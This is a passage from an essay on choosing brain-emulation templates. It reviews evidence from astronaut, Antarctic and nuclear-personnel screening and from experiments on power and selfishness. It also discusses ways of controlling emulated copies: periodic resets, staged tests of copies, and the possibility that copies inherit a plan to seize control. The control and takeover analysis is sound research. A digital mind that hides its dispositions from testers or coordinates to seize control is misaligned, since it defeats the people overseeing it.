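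Records are also fairly hard to fake. A candidate can't undo a conviction, though courts in some places can seal one, and he may not disclose a country he has lived in or a former name. Brain structure is even harder to fake, but it is at best indirectly related to conduct. Questionnaires are easy to fake because the candidate controls the answers, and most of the items are about feelings and attitudes rather than conduct. Informants have seen the candidate's conduct, but their memories are selective and he can influence them. The most useful informants would be those who left the candidate's life before the project existed.

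A few studies have tested whether one source adds to another. Falk and colleagues compared people who had three or more violent convictions with people who had one or two. People with a diagnosed personality disorder had 2.3 times the odds of being in the group with three or more, after adjustment for sex, other crimes, drug problems and an early first conviction. Medical records therefore seem to add information to criminal records. But the data didn't show whether the diagnosis or the convictions came first, and some people may have been diagnosed only because of their crimes.

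Brain activity may also add predictive information. In the study of 96 released prisoners described earlier, low activity in the anterior cingulate was still linked to rearrest after Aharoni and colleagues adjusted for age, psychopathy ratings and drug use. The study was small, and a record check would already have ruled out all the men in it.

The most relevant test involved people who had already passed a screening. In 2004 Edna Fiedler and colleagues reported on 1,080 Air Force recruits who, at the end of basic training, had rated themselves and others in their training group for signs of personality disorder. Self-ratings and peer ratings each predicted to some extent who left the service early, and the two together predicted it better than either alone, though the peers had known each other for only about six weeks. But early discharge is very different from cruelty, and recruits who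 rate each other for a study have less reason to lie than the friends of someone who hopes to be emulated.

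## Evidence from long observation of screened crews and custodians

Space agencies and polar programs carefully screen crews who will live in isolation, then watch them for months or years. The United States military does the same with people who handle nuclear weapons or dangerous pathogens. These organizations' experience is the best guide to the last stage of the procedure that Feygin and colleagues propose, in which finalists live with each other and with the researchers. But the organizations mostly want to keep out people who might break down, quarrel or get careless, and a cruel person with good self-control may do none of these things.

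### Astronauts

Psychologists who help choose astronauts divide the job into two steps. First they "select out" applicants who have a psychiatric disorder or seem likely to develop one. Then they "select in" from the rest, looking for people who will work well and be easy to live with in a cramped space. NASA thoroughly tested the finalists for its first group of astronauts, chosen in 1959. For years afterwards it relied mainly on psychiatric interviews, and it developed systematic ways of selecting in only when it was planning long stays on a space station.

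In its 2008–09 astronaut selection, the Japanese space agency had ten finalists live together for just a week in a sealed chamber while assessors watched them on camera. Mary Roach describes one of the tasks in *Packing for Mars* (2010). The finalists had to fold a great many paper cranes, and the assessors checked whether the creases got sloppier as the deadline approached. This is a clever test of patience because candidates can't talk their way through it, but it would not screen out someone who is both patient and cruel.

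NASA has chosen only about 370 astronauts since 1959, and serious misconduct among them is so rare that nobody can work out which test scores predict it. The best-known case is Lisa Nowak, whom NASA selected in 1996 and who flew on the space shuttle in 2006. In February 2007 she drove from Houston to Orlando and attacked a romantic rival with pepper spray. She later pleaded guilty to burglary and battery. She had passed a strict selection process and worked for more than ten years among colleagues who knew her well.

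### Crews in isolation

People who spend the winter at an Antarctic station usually cannot leave for most of a year. Polar programs therefore screen them, but some develop problems anyway. In the 1990s researchers interviewed 313 people who had wintered at two American stations, and about 5% had symptoms that met the criteria for a psychiatric disorder.

ABC News' *Fear at isolated Antarctica base as man accused of attacking colleague, threats* cites a 2022 report in which 59% of women in the United States Antarctic program said they had experienced harassment or assault while there. That figure covers the whole program, so it does not show how screened winter crews behave.

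Cameras do not always stop people from misbehaving. On New Year's Eve 1999, during an isolation experiment in a Moscow chamber, two Russian participants had a bloody fistfight and the Russian commander kissed a Canadian woman against her will, even though all of them knew that researchers were recording them.

Other crews have lived together peacefully for much longer. Six men spent 520 days in a simulated Mars mission in Moscow in 2010 and 2011 and reported far more conflicts with mission control than with each other. Reuters' *Crew from Nasa's simulated Mars mission emerges after 378 days in isolation* (2026) covers the end of NASA's latest simulation, in which four people lived together in Houston for just over a year. A carefully chosen group can evidently get along for that long, so an emulation project would learn little about any one finalist from a quiet year.

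### People who handle nuclear weapons and pathogens

The American military's Personnel Reliability Program covers people who work with nuclear weapons. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) describes how it worked at the end of the Cold War. Candidates went through a background investigation, a security clearance, a medical evaluation, a review of their personnel files and an interview that explained the program. They did not have to take a standard psychological test. The program relied mainly on watching people after they started work.

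Commanders, supervisors, medical staff, personnel offices and peers all monitor members, according to an Air Force colonel quoted by Whiteman Air Force Base. Members must also report changes in their own lives that could affect their work, and the standards also apply off duty. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, lists the signs that can lead a commander to suspend or remove someone. They include emotional and personality disorders, debts, unexplained wealth, crime, sexual harassment, drug or alcohol misuse, and security violations.

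Abrams obtained the Defense Department's annual figures for removals:

| Year | People in the program | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1980 | 114,028 | 5,327 | 4.7% |
| 1985 | 101,598 | 3,293 | 3.2% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Everyone removed had earlier passed the screening. If commanders removed a steady 3% a year, they would remove about 14% of a newly certified group within five years. But few of the people removed were necessarily dangerous. Over the whole period, 30% of removals were for drug abuse, 16% for courts-martial, serious convictions or contempt for authority, 15% for poor attitude, 11% for alcohol and 8% for negligence. The remaining 20% were for mental, physical or character traits that made someone unreliable. Abrams thinks the removal rate fell mainly because the military introduced drug testing and a zero-tolerance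 policy in 1981.

The program also missed some very dangerous people. Abrams describes a series of violent incidents connected with the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, where 1,024 people were certified. In July 1989 a technician who helped control a submarine's nuclear missiles suffocated an elderly couple in their home. In August police arrested a former commander at the base who had stabbed two people to death. In January 1990 another missile technician, Shyam David Drizpaul, shot two crewmates and then a pawnshop clerk. Recent reviews had found nothing that would have disqualified any of the killers. Abrams chose Bangor because of this cluster, so these cases are weak evidence of the rate elsewhere.

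People around Drizpaul knew that he drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but nobody told his superiors. An emulation project could have the same problem if a candidate's companions thought that reporting him would be disloyal, or assumed that someone else had already done it.

Official monitoring can also distract from its purpose. GAO describes two 2014 reviews of the American nuclear forces that found frequent, intrusive inspections had left units more focused on preparing for inspectors than on making sure their people were reliable. The Defense Department has since simplified the rules. At the end of 2016, it had 10,603 people certified under the program and 36,464 Air Force security staff under a separate one.

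The military has extended personnel reliability programs to people who work with dangerous pathogens. Since 2012, federal rules have required civilian laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens to assess staff before giving them access and to keep assessing them afterwards. The Department of Energy goes further for its most sensitive nuclear jobs. A psychologist interviews applicants and employees, who also take cognitive tests and complete a questionnaire on mental disorders, according to Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*.

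Baweja and colleagues advised the Pentagon on whether to test all its applicants in this way to prevent insider attacks. They reviewed the research, interviewed nine experts and concluded that testing every applicant would be premature, partly because applicants would probably misrepresent themselves. They recommended testing only people in the riskiest jobs, and testing them again if colleagues raised concerns, because a person's risk changes over time.

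### How well selection ratings predict later conduct

Probably the most informative Antarctic study, published by Lawrence Palinkas and colleagues in 2000, covered 657 American men who wintered there between 1963 and 1974. Before they left, the men answered questionnaires about their background, their personality and what they wanted from other people. Later, crewmates and supervisors rated how well each man had done, crewmates named the ideal winterers, and the men reported their own symptoms of depression. The questionnaire answers, together with the size of the station and the harshness of the site, explained between 9% and 17% of the variation in these outcomes, equivalent to a correlation of 0.30 to 0.41.

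This is a decent result for questionnaires, but someone can do well over a polar winter without being a good person. The men who did better tended to be emotionally stable, less outgoing and less in need of affection from others. Someone who doesn't care much about other people could fit that description well. A project that borrowed its standards from polar programs might therefore favor callous candidates.

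The Swedish study *Psychological assessments predict insider threat risk-mitigation measures, but only marginally* (Lilja-Lolax, Alm and Annell, 2026) looked at misconduct more directly. It drew on people who had volunteered for military training between 2010 and 2017, and compared 650 who later faced a security investigation that led to a formal decision about their access with 650 who did not but had the same mix of jobs. At least 72% of the investigated people had committed crimes, most often drug offenses and violence.

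The ratings from the selection interviews predicted very little. The rating of general psychological functioning, which included emotional stability and social skills, did not reliably distinguish the two groups. The other rating covered suitability for command, including dependability and responsibility. Each step up on its three-step scale went with roughly 30% lower odds of a security case, but the groups' average ratings differed by only about 0.18 standard deviations, a correlation of about 0.09. A test that weak would correctly classify about 54% of each group. If 1% of candidates were dangerous, about 0.87% of those who passed would be dangerous.

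Disagreement between assessors is probably not the main reason. *The Prospective Power of Personality Factors for Family Formation and Dissolution Processes* reports that Swedish military psychologists agreed fairly well when they rated recordings of each other's interviews. But the ratings were broad judgments of fitness for service, not designed to detect callousness or cruelty. The armed forces had also reduced the nine-point scale to three points to protect people's identities, which discards information.

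A further reason is that selection removes many of the low scorers whose failures would have shown that the test worked. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Forces sent more than a thousand men to pilot training whatever their test scores. The psychologist Robert Thorndike reported that the scores correlated at 0.64 with success in training among all 1,036 men he analyzed. Among the 136 who would have qualified under the usual standard, the correlation was only 0.18, because those men all had high scores and the small differences between them did little to predict success.

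Most of the Swedish volunteers had met minimum requirements, and astronauts have passed a far stricter selection. A weak correlation within such a group could therefore appear whether or not the selection was useful. To find out which, an organization would have to admit people who had failed, as the Air Forces did, and nobody will do that for custody of nuclear weapons. An emulation project could at least follow the volunteers it rejected, with their consent, and see whether they later behaved worse than those who passed.

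In 289 of the 650 Swedish cases, the main problem already existed when the person was selected, and had existed for about three years on average. The selectors had either missed it or known about it and not done enough. Better background checks might have caught some of these people without any improvement in psychology.

### Bruce Ivins

In the fall of 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in the United States, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked at the Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland since 1980. He killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court decided whether he was guilty.

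A federal judge authorized the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, a group of psychiatric and forensic experts, to study Ivins's mental health and draw lessons for preventing future attacks. In its March 2011 report, the panel concluded that Ivins had shown signs of instability for decades and should never have received a security clearance (Washington Times, 2011). Ivins had not disclosed his mental illness on medical forms, and officials had not followed up on his troubling behavior. Colleagues knew him as an amusing man who juggled and played the organ in church.

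According to Good Morning America, the panel found that the disqualifying information was in Ivins's medical record and that Army staff could have had access to it if they had pursued it. Instead, they relied on what he chose to put on a form. Self-report is a poor way to learn about anyone's mental health, even when the person doesn't intend to deceive. *Low validity of self-report in identifying recent mental health diagnosis* reports that the answers of American troops about to deploy to Afghanistan in 2007 were not a good guide to whether a doctor had recently diagnosed them.

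The panel's view of Ivins's guilt depends partly on the FBI's. Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011) reports that the panel reviewed the FBI's investigative documents and found its case persuasive. The panel also wrote that Ivins was psychologically disposed to send the letters, but people who already believe a man is a murderer will find sinister things in his psychiatric file. A commentary in The Hospitalist warned that Ivins's distasteful traits and behavior might convince readers of his guilt.

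A National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to prove that Ivins did it either (quoted in KUNC, 2011). The committee examined the biological, physical and chemical evidence but not the behavioral evidence.

The lesson for screeners mostly holds despite this doubt. Even if Ivins was innocent, he worked with anthrax for many years because nobody read the record that should have disqualified him. But the case does not show screeners what to look for. Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) notes that no member of the panel believed that a psychological profile of bioterrorists exists.

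### The allegations at SANAE IV

SANAE IV is a South African research station in Antarctica, more than 4,000 kilometers from South Africa. Nine people were to spend about 13 months there from early 2025. The Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment's *Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment on Sunday Times article related to Antarctica* describes the government's screening beforehand, which covered technical skills, psychology, medical history and how candidates had got on with other people. An independent professional gave each candidate a psychometric assessment of whether they could cope with isolation and close quarters. Those who passed then trained together. None of the assessments raised concerns.

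The ship left for Antarctica on 1 February 2025. On 27 February the department received a report that a team member had assaulted a colleague, whom ABC News identifies as the base leader. A team member wrote in an email that the alleged attacker's behavior had become deeply disturbing and that they feared becoming his next victim. The Sunday Times, a South African newspaper, reported that he had also made a death threat. The department said that it was investigating allegations of sexual harassment but that reports of sexual assault were wrong.

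The man wrote an apology, agreed to further psychological evaluation and, according to the department, expressed remorse. Counselors spoke to the team remotely almost every day. Modise (2025) reported on 25 March that a disciplinary process was under way. Nobody left the base, and the next planned supply ship was due in December.

The email's author claimed that the team had raised concerns about the man while he could still have gone home on the ship, according to the Sunday Independent's *SA not removing Antarctic base member accused of assault* (2025). But the department said that no incident had required anyone to return, and that it would have replaced the person immediately if one had. If the author was right, the man's companions noticed something within weeks that the formal assessment had missed.

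South Africa's Antarctic program, SANAP, still uses this kind of screening. Its 2026 recruitment notice, *Marion Island 2027–2028 Overwintering Team*, requires security vetting, a medical examination and a psychometric assessment.

The allegations do not show that the assessment is worthless. To judge it, we would need to know how many violent people it had rejected and how many peaceful crews it had helped to choose. The Ivins case is limited in the same way, since many scientists have had psychiatric treatment and never hurt anyone. Cases like these reach the public only because something seems to have gone wrong, so they can show that a particular safeguard can fail, and sometimes how, but not how often.

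### How long people can keep up an act

Nobody seems to have measured how long a cruel person can pretend to be kind, and we can't assume that the effort makes everyone slip eventually. According to an older theory in psychology, self-control draws on a limited supply of energy and runs down with use, which would make pretending hard to sustain. But when 23 laboratories jointly repeated a standard experiment on more than 2,000 people in 2016, they found almost no effect. Kindness may also get easier to imitate with practice, as good manners do.

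People who have little to gain from impressing an observer relax quickly. In a 2006 study, Kenneth Leonard and Melkiory Masatu found that doctors in Tanzania treated patients more thoroughly when a research team arrived to watch, but the improvement disappeared after about 10 to 15 patients. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to see ordinary behavior through observation, though the doctors' careers did not depend on the result.

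When people do have something to gain, they may behave well only until they get it. Andrea Ichino and Regina Riphahn followed 858 new employees of an Italian bank, who could easily be fired during their first three months but were well protected afterwards. Once they were protected, the employees, especially the men, took significantly more days off. They had apparently been on their best behavior throughout the trial period. A candidate for emulation could do the same for a year if he knew the decision would come at the end of it.

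Some murderers have hidden their crimes for decades. Dennis Rader killed ten people in Kansas between 1974 and 1991, and was a married father, a Cub Scout leader and the president of his church council when police caught him in 2005. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed at least 215 patients over 23 years, according to a public inquiry, while many of his other patients thought highly of him. These men are extreme exceptions, and nobody knows how many people like them were never caught. But their cases show that people can live or work with someone for years without learning that he is dangerous.

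Rader and Shipman also had time alone with their victims, which a member of an isolated crew would lack. They only had to keep their cruelty separate from the rest of their lives, not suppress it. A sadist watched day and night would have to suppress it altogether. That could be harder, but someone who expected to live forever as a reward might find it quite bearable.

A simple calculation shows what this means for the length of the observation. Suppose that a dangerous candidate has some fixed chance each month of doing something that gives him away. The table shows how likely he is to remain undetected:

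| Chance of a slip per month | Undetected after 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 8% | almost 0% |
| 3% | 69% | 48% | 3% |
| 1% | 89% | 79% | 30% |

A year of observation is much more likely to expose people who slip easily than those who rarely do. If half of the dangerous candidates had a 10% chance of slipping each month and half had a 1% chance, about 58% would remain undetected after one year and 43% after two. About nine in ten of those left after two years would be from the group with the 1% chance, so each further year would detect fewer people than the one before. The real chances are unknown, and they probably depend more on what happens to a candidate than on how many months have passed.

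### What living together should involve

The cases above give no clear minimum for how long finalists should live together. The alleged assault at SANAE IV happened within four weeks of the ship's departure, while Nowak's came more than ten years after her selection. When problems first arose after selection in the Swedish study, they began about four years later on average, so a one-year trial would have ended before most of them. Many of those problems may have been new, such as a drug habit, rather than something the person had been hiding.

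Cold, darkness, boredom and lack of sleep tend to make people irritable, so isolation is a reasonable test for reactive aggression. It is a poor test for callousness or sadism because crew members are roughly equal and depend on each other to stay alive. Even a thoroughly selfish crew member has good reason to cooperate, while an emulation in charge of a thousand others would have much less reason to.

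A better trial would give candidates power and make it tempting to abuse. Each finalist could run the house for a month, assigning chores, controlling the budget and settling disputes. The project could arrange for somebody to make an expensive mistake and see how the person in charge treated them. It should give more weight to what the cooks, cleaners and technicians say about the finalists than to what the finalists say about each other, because the staff have less reason to lie and each finalist has something to gain if a rival fails.

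Everyone in the house would need a confidential way to report concerns like those raised about Drizpaul to someone outside who could act on them. The project should also be able to remove a candidate the same day. That rules out a real polar station, where victims have to go on living with the person who harmed them. Even in an ordinary house, the project would be deliberately exposing people to someone who might be dangerous, and it would have to tell them.

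Suppose that 20 finalists enter the house, each with a residual risk of 0.25% from earlier tests. There is a 95% chance that none of them is dangerous, so the year will probably pass peacefully whether or not the observers are competent. If a dangerous person had a 50% chance of revealing himself during the year, a clean year would cut each finalist's risk to about 0.13%. That is a real gain, but after a pleasant year with the finalists, the observers will probably think it is larger.

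The evidence from the Italian bank suggests one easy improvement. The project could tell the winners that it had chosen them, then keep watching them for years before any scan, as the military keeps watching people it has already certified. This would cause little delay if the project scanned only people who were dying, as it should while scanning destroys the brain. A template chosen at fifty might live for another thirty years, and the project could drop him at any point. He would know this, and a very disciplined person could behave well until the end. But he would have to do so around people he had stopped trying to impress, through illness, bereavement, quarrels over money and perhaps a divorce.

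## Whether conduct before the scan predicts conduct after it

The obvious objection to screening is that the change in circumstances after the scan could affect a copy's conduct more than the template's character does. A project might check a template's past, watch him run a house full of strangers and keep in touch with him until he dies. It would then know how he behaved as a man with a body, neighbors and a boss, but a copy of him might have none of these.

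### How different a copy's situation would be

Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that faster hardware might let emulations think much faster than people. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation would live through thirty years in about eleven days. If it talked to a biological person, a one-second pause would feel like about 17 minutes. It would probably talk mostly to other emulations, perhaps to copies of itself, which would share its blind spots. If it managed other emulations, it might be able to pause, copy or delete them, powers no human boss has had over staff.

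Psychologists have argued for decades about whether character or circumstances matter more, but the measured effects of situations on conduct are not much larger than those of personality. In 1968 Walter Mischel pointed out that personality scores rarely correlate above 0.30 with what people do in a particular situation, and many readers concluded that conduct depends mostly on the situation. In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of several famous experiments on situations, including Stanley Milgram's on obedience, into correlations and got values between 0.36 and 0.42. Traits also predict a person's average conduct over many situations better than they predict a single act.

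So character and circumstances both affect how people behave in ordinary life. But emulation would change a person's circumstances far more than any of these experiments did, and the larger the change, the less well past conduct predicts later conduct.

### How stable character is

People's personalities change over time, even without emulation. In 2000 Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio combined 152 studies that measured personality more than once. Scores on the same trait, taken about seven years apart, correlated at 0.54 in college-age people and at about 0.74 in people between 50 and 70. A project would therefore do better to choose older templates.

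A correlation of 0.74 still allows large changes at the extremes. If callousness were that stable and followed a bell curve, about a third of the most callous 1% at the second measurement would have been outside the most callous 5% at the first, though some of this apparent change would be measurement error. People change more over longer periods. In 2018 Rodica Damian and colleagues reported on 1,795 Americans who had taken a personality test in high school and again 50 years later. The average correlation was 0.31, even after correction for measurement error. That figure may understate how stable someone scanned at 60 would be, because the 50 years included the participants' twenties, when people change a lot.

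There is less research on dark traits. Donald Lynam and colleagues found in 2007 that psychopathy ratings of boys at 13 correlated at 0.31 with clinicians' ratings of them at 24. In 1994 Timothy Harpur and Robert Hare compared 889 male prisoners aged 16 to 70. The older men scored lower on the impulsive and antisocial side of psychopathy, but just as high on the callous side. This suggests that callousness lasts, although the study compared men of different ages instead of following the same men as they aged. Nobody seems to have measured sadism in the same adults over decades.

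These figures probably overstate how stable a copy would be. Living people mostly keep the same body and often the same spouse, friends and kind of work, which helps keep them stable. A copy would lose much of that on its first day, and a fast copy could live through the seven years of a typical study in two and a half days.

### Experiments that give people power

Power is the part of a copy's situation that researchers have studied most. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) gave business students in Switzerland real control over other students' pay. In the first experiment, the researchers picked 162 of 478 students at random to be leaders. Each leader had one or three anonymous followers in the same room and made one decision about how to split the money. By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. A leader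 could give up 10 points to raise the followers' pay, or take an extra 50 points, which cost the followers 60 in total. Some leaders could also take an extra 150 points, at a total cost to the followers of 180.

Leaders with one follower and three options had an estimated 39% chance of enriching themselves at their followers' expense. With three followers and four options, the chance was 78%. With only one of these two kinds of extra power, it was about 60%.

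The experiment changed more than how much power leaders had, so it is weaker evidence that power corrupts than it appears. The fourth option tripled a leader's maximum gain. It also split the 60-point loss among three followers instead of placing it on one, so each lost only 20. Some leaders may have responded to the bigger temptation or the less noticeable harm. A copy with a lot of power would face both, though, so the result is a warning either way.

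In the second experiment, 168 leaders made 15 decisions each. Beforehand, Bendahan and colleagues asked everyone what a responsible leader would do, and told the group that about 3% had endorsed the selfish option. After five rounds, 72 of the leaders gained two more followers, and after ten rounds they could also choose the very selfish option. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness, 47% of those whose power stayed low never chose a selfish option in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those who gained power.

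The students had also filled in a questionnaire on honesty. Leaders who scored higher on it made fewer selfish choices at the start, but the study found no sign that honesty weakened the effect of gaining power. A study of this size could have missed a moderate protective effect. Even if there is none, selecting honest templates would still be worthwhile, because their copies would start out less selfish.

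Power increased selfishness more in leaders with high testosterone. If this finding holds up, the way engineers model a copy's hormones could affect its conduct, perhaps without their meaning it to. But the sample was small for this kind of result, and the men had over five times as much testosterone as the women, which makes the effects of sex and testosterone hard to separate.

Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, in *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019), used the same payoffs with 149 student leaders at another European university. Their counts give these shares of leaders who chose a selfish option:

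| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 10 of 42 (24%) | 23 of 43 (53%) |
| Three followers | 9 of 34 (26%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

Leaders with more options were again more selfish, but leaders with more followers were not. Extra followers alone had also made little difference in Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment. The effect of options is somewhat fragile, because it was no longer statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues put back 14 leaders they had excluded because their sessions were too small to keep everyone anonymous. Together, the two papers suggest that people become more selfish when they can gain more by it, but it is unclear whether commanding more people has any effect of its own.

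The power to punish is closer to the power a copy might hold over other emulations. Hoeft and Mill (2024), in *Abuse of power*, put people in groups of four for thirty rounds. Each round, everyone got 20 tokens and could put some into a common pot, which benefited the group but cost the contributor. One randomly chosen member could punish the others in every round. Hoeft and Mill counted it as abuse when the punisher penalized someone who had contributed more than the punisher had. Over 80% of punishers did this at least once. Some punishers had enough power to wipe out anyone's earnings for the round, and abuse in this group grew over time. Showing everyone what each member had contributed reduced abuse among these punishers, but not among the weaker ones.

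Once in thirty rounds is a low threshold for abuse, and losing some tokens is a minor harm. But if four out of five randomly chosen people abuse power a little, a screen that rejects the most callous 1% will hardly change that proportion. A project would have to limit and supervise copies even if every template were an ordinary decent person.

### Doubts about the research

Many other studies of power gave participants no actual power. Researchers instead asked them to remember a time when they had it, then looked for changes in their behavior. In a well-known 2006 study, people who did this were more likely to draw a letter E on their foreheads the right way round for themselves, so that it looked backwards to everyone else. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people worse at seeing others' perspectives. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* lists one replication, part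 of a large project called Many Labs 3, and it failed. Lammers et al. suggest that such studies may fail when participants find it hard to recall having power, which could be true but is also a convenient explanation for a failed result.

A related claim, that people of high social status behave less ethically, rests partly on field studies published in 2012. *Social Status and Unethical Behavior* reports two large replications that found no such link. Popular accounts often merge this claim with the finding about power, though status and power are different.

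The meta-analysis *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) combined 813 samples, totalling 269,534 participants, and found good support for the theory that power makes people pay more attention to rewards and act with less restraint. Another meta-analysis, *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024), combined 106 results from 14,871 people and found no significant overall effect of temporary power on helping, giving and cooperation. These findings can both be true, because people who act with less restraint may be generous or selfish.

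Zhu and colleagues also found that the effect depended on whether others could see the behavior. When they could, power made people more helpful, by 0.75 standard deviations. When they couldn't, power seemed to make people less helpful, by 0.37, though this could have been chance. If the pattern is real, an emulation project that openly watched a candidate use power would get too favorable an impression. But only ten results came from visible behavior, and four of these appear to be two experiments entered twice, once from an unpublished source and once from a published one. The group sizes and the shares of women match exactly.

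### Whether power changes people, reveals them or attracts the wrong ones

People who say that power corrupts may mean any of three things. Power may change what someone wants, or it may remove their reasons for not acting on wishes they already had. Or powerful people may behave badly because bad people seek power. The right precaution for an emulation project depends on which is true. If power changes what people want, the project can discard a changed copy and start a fresh one. If power only removes their reasons for holding back, this would not help, because the fresh copy would have the same wishes. If the problem is who seeks power, the project should change how it recruits.

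There is some evidence that gaining power can change people. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes an experiment in which researchers told 206 people that they had earned the best leadership score, then told half of them that they would be the boss in a group task. Among people with high testosterone, the bosses became more narcissistic. The increase was in the exploitative, entitled side of narcissism, which Mead and colleagues (2018) had expected to matter most because of its links to harmful behavior. But a higher questionnaire score on the day someone becomes boss could reflect a passing mood, and the researchers did not check whether the increase lasted after the power was gone.

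Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* (2017) quotes Michelle Obama's remark about her husband's job, "Being president doesn't change who you are. It reveals who you are." *Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) provides the best-known evidence for this idea. It surveyed 173 working adults and measured their moral identity, meaning how important it was to them to be caring, fair and generous. Feeling powerful was associated with more selfishness in people with a weak moral identity and less in people with a strong one.

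The laboratory experiment had the same pattern. First, 102 students wrote about either a time when they had power or an ordinary day. Each could then take up to ten points from a shared pool to improve their chances in a $100 lottery, but if the group took too much, there would be no lottery. Those who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5.

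This is encouraging, because it means a project could pick people who behave better when they have power. But the experiment used the recall method that has failed elsewhere, and the difference was two points in a lottery. The result also conflicts with Bendahan and colleagues' finding that honest leaders with real power became more selfish too. Honesty and moral identity are different measures, so both results could be right. I expect the study with real power and real money to be the better guide to what copies would do, though neither study had stakes close to those of running an economy.

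*Gender differences in dishonesty when leaders make decisions* (Grosch, Müller and colleagues, 2025) directly tests the claim that power attracts the wrong people. Participants rolled a die on a computer and reported the result. They were paid three euros for each dot they reported, except that a six paid nothing. The computer recorded the true result, so the researchers knew who had lied. Participants then said whether they wanted to lead a team of three and report a roll on its behalf. Men who had lied for themselves were more likely to want to lead, but there was no such link among women.

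When women could apply to be leaders, they lied more in that role than they had for themselves, but the increase was not significant when the computer chose leaders at random. A follow-up suggested that women leaders lied when they expected most of their team to do the same. So the way an organization picks its leaders may affect how they behave afterwards, as well as who applies. This is another reason to invite candidates at random.

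All three claims probably contain some truth. The experiments best support a more modest claim, that many ordinary people take more for themselves when they stand to gain more. None of the experiments shows that power makes a kind person enjoy cruelty, so screening for sadism still makes sense even if screening for ordinary greed is nearly hopeless.

### Choosing people who have already held power well

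One reply to the objection is that a project could choose templates who have already held power and used it decently. A head teacher, prison governor or factory owner has had many chances to bully people who could not easily fight back. Their record is useful evidence whether power reveals character or changes it, because any change has already had time to happen. A project could also give extra credit to candidates who gave up power when they could have kept it.

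But these people held far less power than a copy might, and laws, newspapers and the risk of dismissal restrained them. A good record can also end abruptly. When Robert Mugabe came to power in Zimbabwe in 1980, he called for reconciliation with his former enemies and won praise abroad. Less than three years later, his soldiers began killing thousands of civilians in Matabeleland. Whether power changed him or he had been like this all along, someone assessing him in 1981 on his first year in office would have been badly wrong.

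Requiring experience of power would also limit the candidates mostly to people who sought it. The project could partly avoid this by looking for people who came to power by accident, such as a daughter who took over the family firm when her father fell ill.

### Short runs and saved states

A second reply is that an operator could repeatedly restart an emulation from a saved state, which no employer can do with a living person. Shulman described how an operator could save an emulation at its most rested and alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done. He proposed the same method for keeping motives stable. Testers would examine copies of a saved state until they clearly understood its loyalties. Working copies would agree to be deleted after a limited time, before experience could change their values, and fresh copies would replace them.

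Limiting each copy to one subjective day deals well with slow drift, because the copy can't grow bitter over decades or get used to obedience. The limit would also keep a copy from spending years looking for weaknesses in its supervision. The operator could still run the copy at high speed. At 1,000 times human speed, an eight-hour day takes about 29 seconds.

Starting a fresh copy each morning does much less to protect against temptation that works quickly, because every copy in the same job would face the same temptation. In an experiment by Bendahan and colleagues, leaders became more selfish within a single laboratory session, soon after they got the option to take more.

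Restoring a copy from a saved state each morning would also restore any dangerous disposition the screening missed, such as sadism. If the person scanned had already planned to seize control whenever a good chance came, every copy would inherit the plan, and the copies could carry it out without communicating. Restoring a saved state would also erase changes for the better, such as a copy's regret at having treated someone badly.

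The method also gives the operator great power. Shulman noted that a government could staff an army and police force with billions of copies of one state, without any ideological drift. He thought the copies could enforce a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Ordinary police officers sometimes grow uneasy about their orders and refuse them, and frequent resets would prevent the copies from doing so.

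Robin Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, objects that the method would be expensive. Copies that work on different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. An operator who keeps returning to one saved version would lose much of this learning, and rivals who let their copies learn would probably innovate faster. Hanson also expects that keeping values the same across large groups would generally be costly. If he is right, commercial pressure would push operators toward longer runs. As a compromise, operators could occasionally save a new state and test it as thoroughly as the first before using it.

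### Testing copies before putting them to work

Once the scan is done, a project could run a kind of test that no living candidate can take. Before giving any copy a real job, it could start thousands of copies from the same saved state, place each in a different staged situation and see what it does. One copy might discover that it can read its colleagues' private messages. Another might have to discipline an emulation that insulted it, or learn that it could hide its own mistake by blaming somebody else.

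These tests have large advantages over living with the candidate for a year. No copy remembers the other tests, so it cannot learn from them what the testers want. The project could place copies in situations that might take decades to come up in one life. It could also separate the effects of power from those of character by giving 1,000 copies authority and leaving another 1,000 without it. Any consistent difference would be due to the authority, since the copies would otherwise be the same person. Scenes would also be easier to stage, because a copy's real work would reach it through software and testers could build the scenes from recordings of real work.

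Shulman also mentions observing the emulation's software directly. Nobody knows how to infer a disposition from a map of neural connections, but testers might learn to recognize some mental states in one particular person. They could ask copies of that person to lie about harmless things, record the activity of every simulated neuron and look for the same pattern in later answers. This is speculation, and the pattern may be quite different when the person lies about something serious, such as a murder.

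### What a clean result proves

Suppose a copy does something seriously harmful in a fraction p of situations of a certain kind. The chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is very close to 3/n. So if testers run n trials and see no failure, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the limit is 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and doctors use it for side effects that have not yet appeared in a clinical trial.

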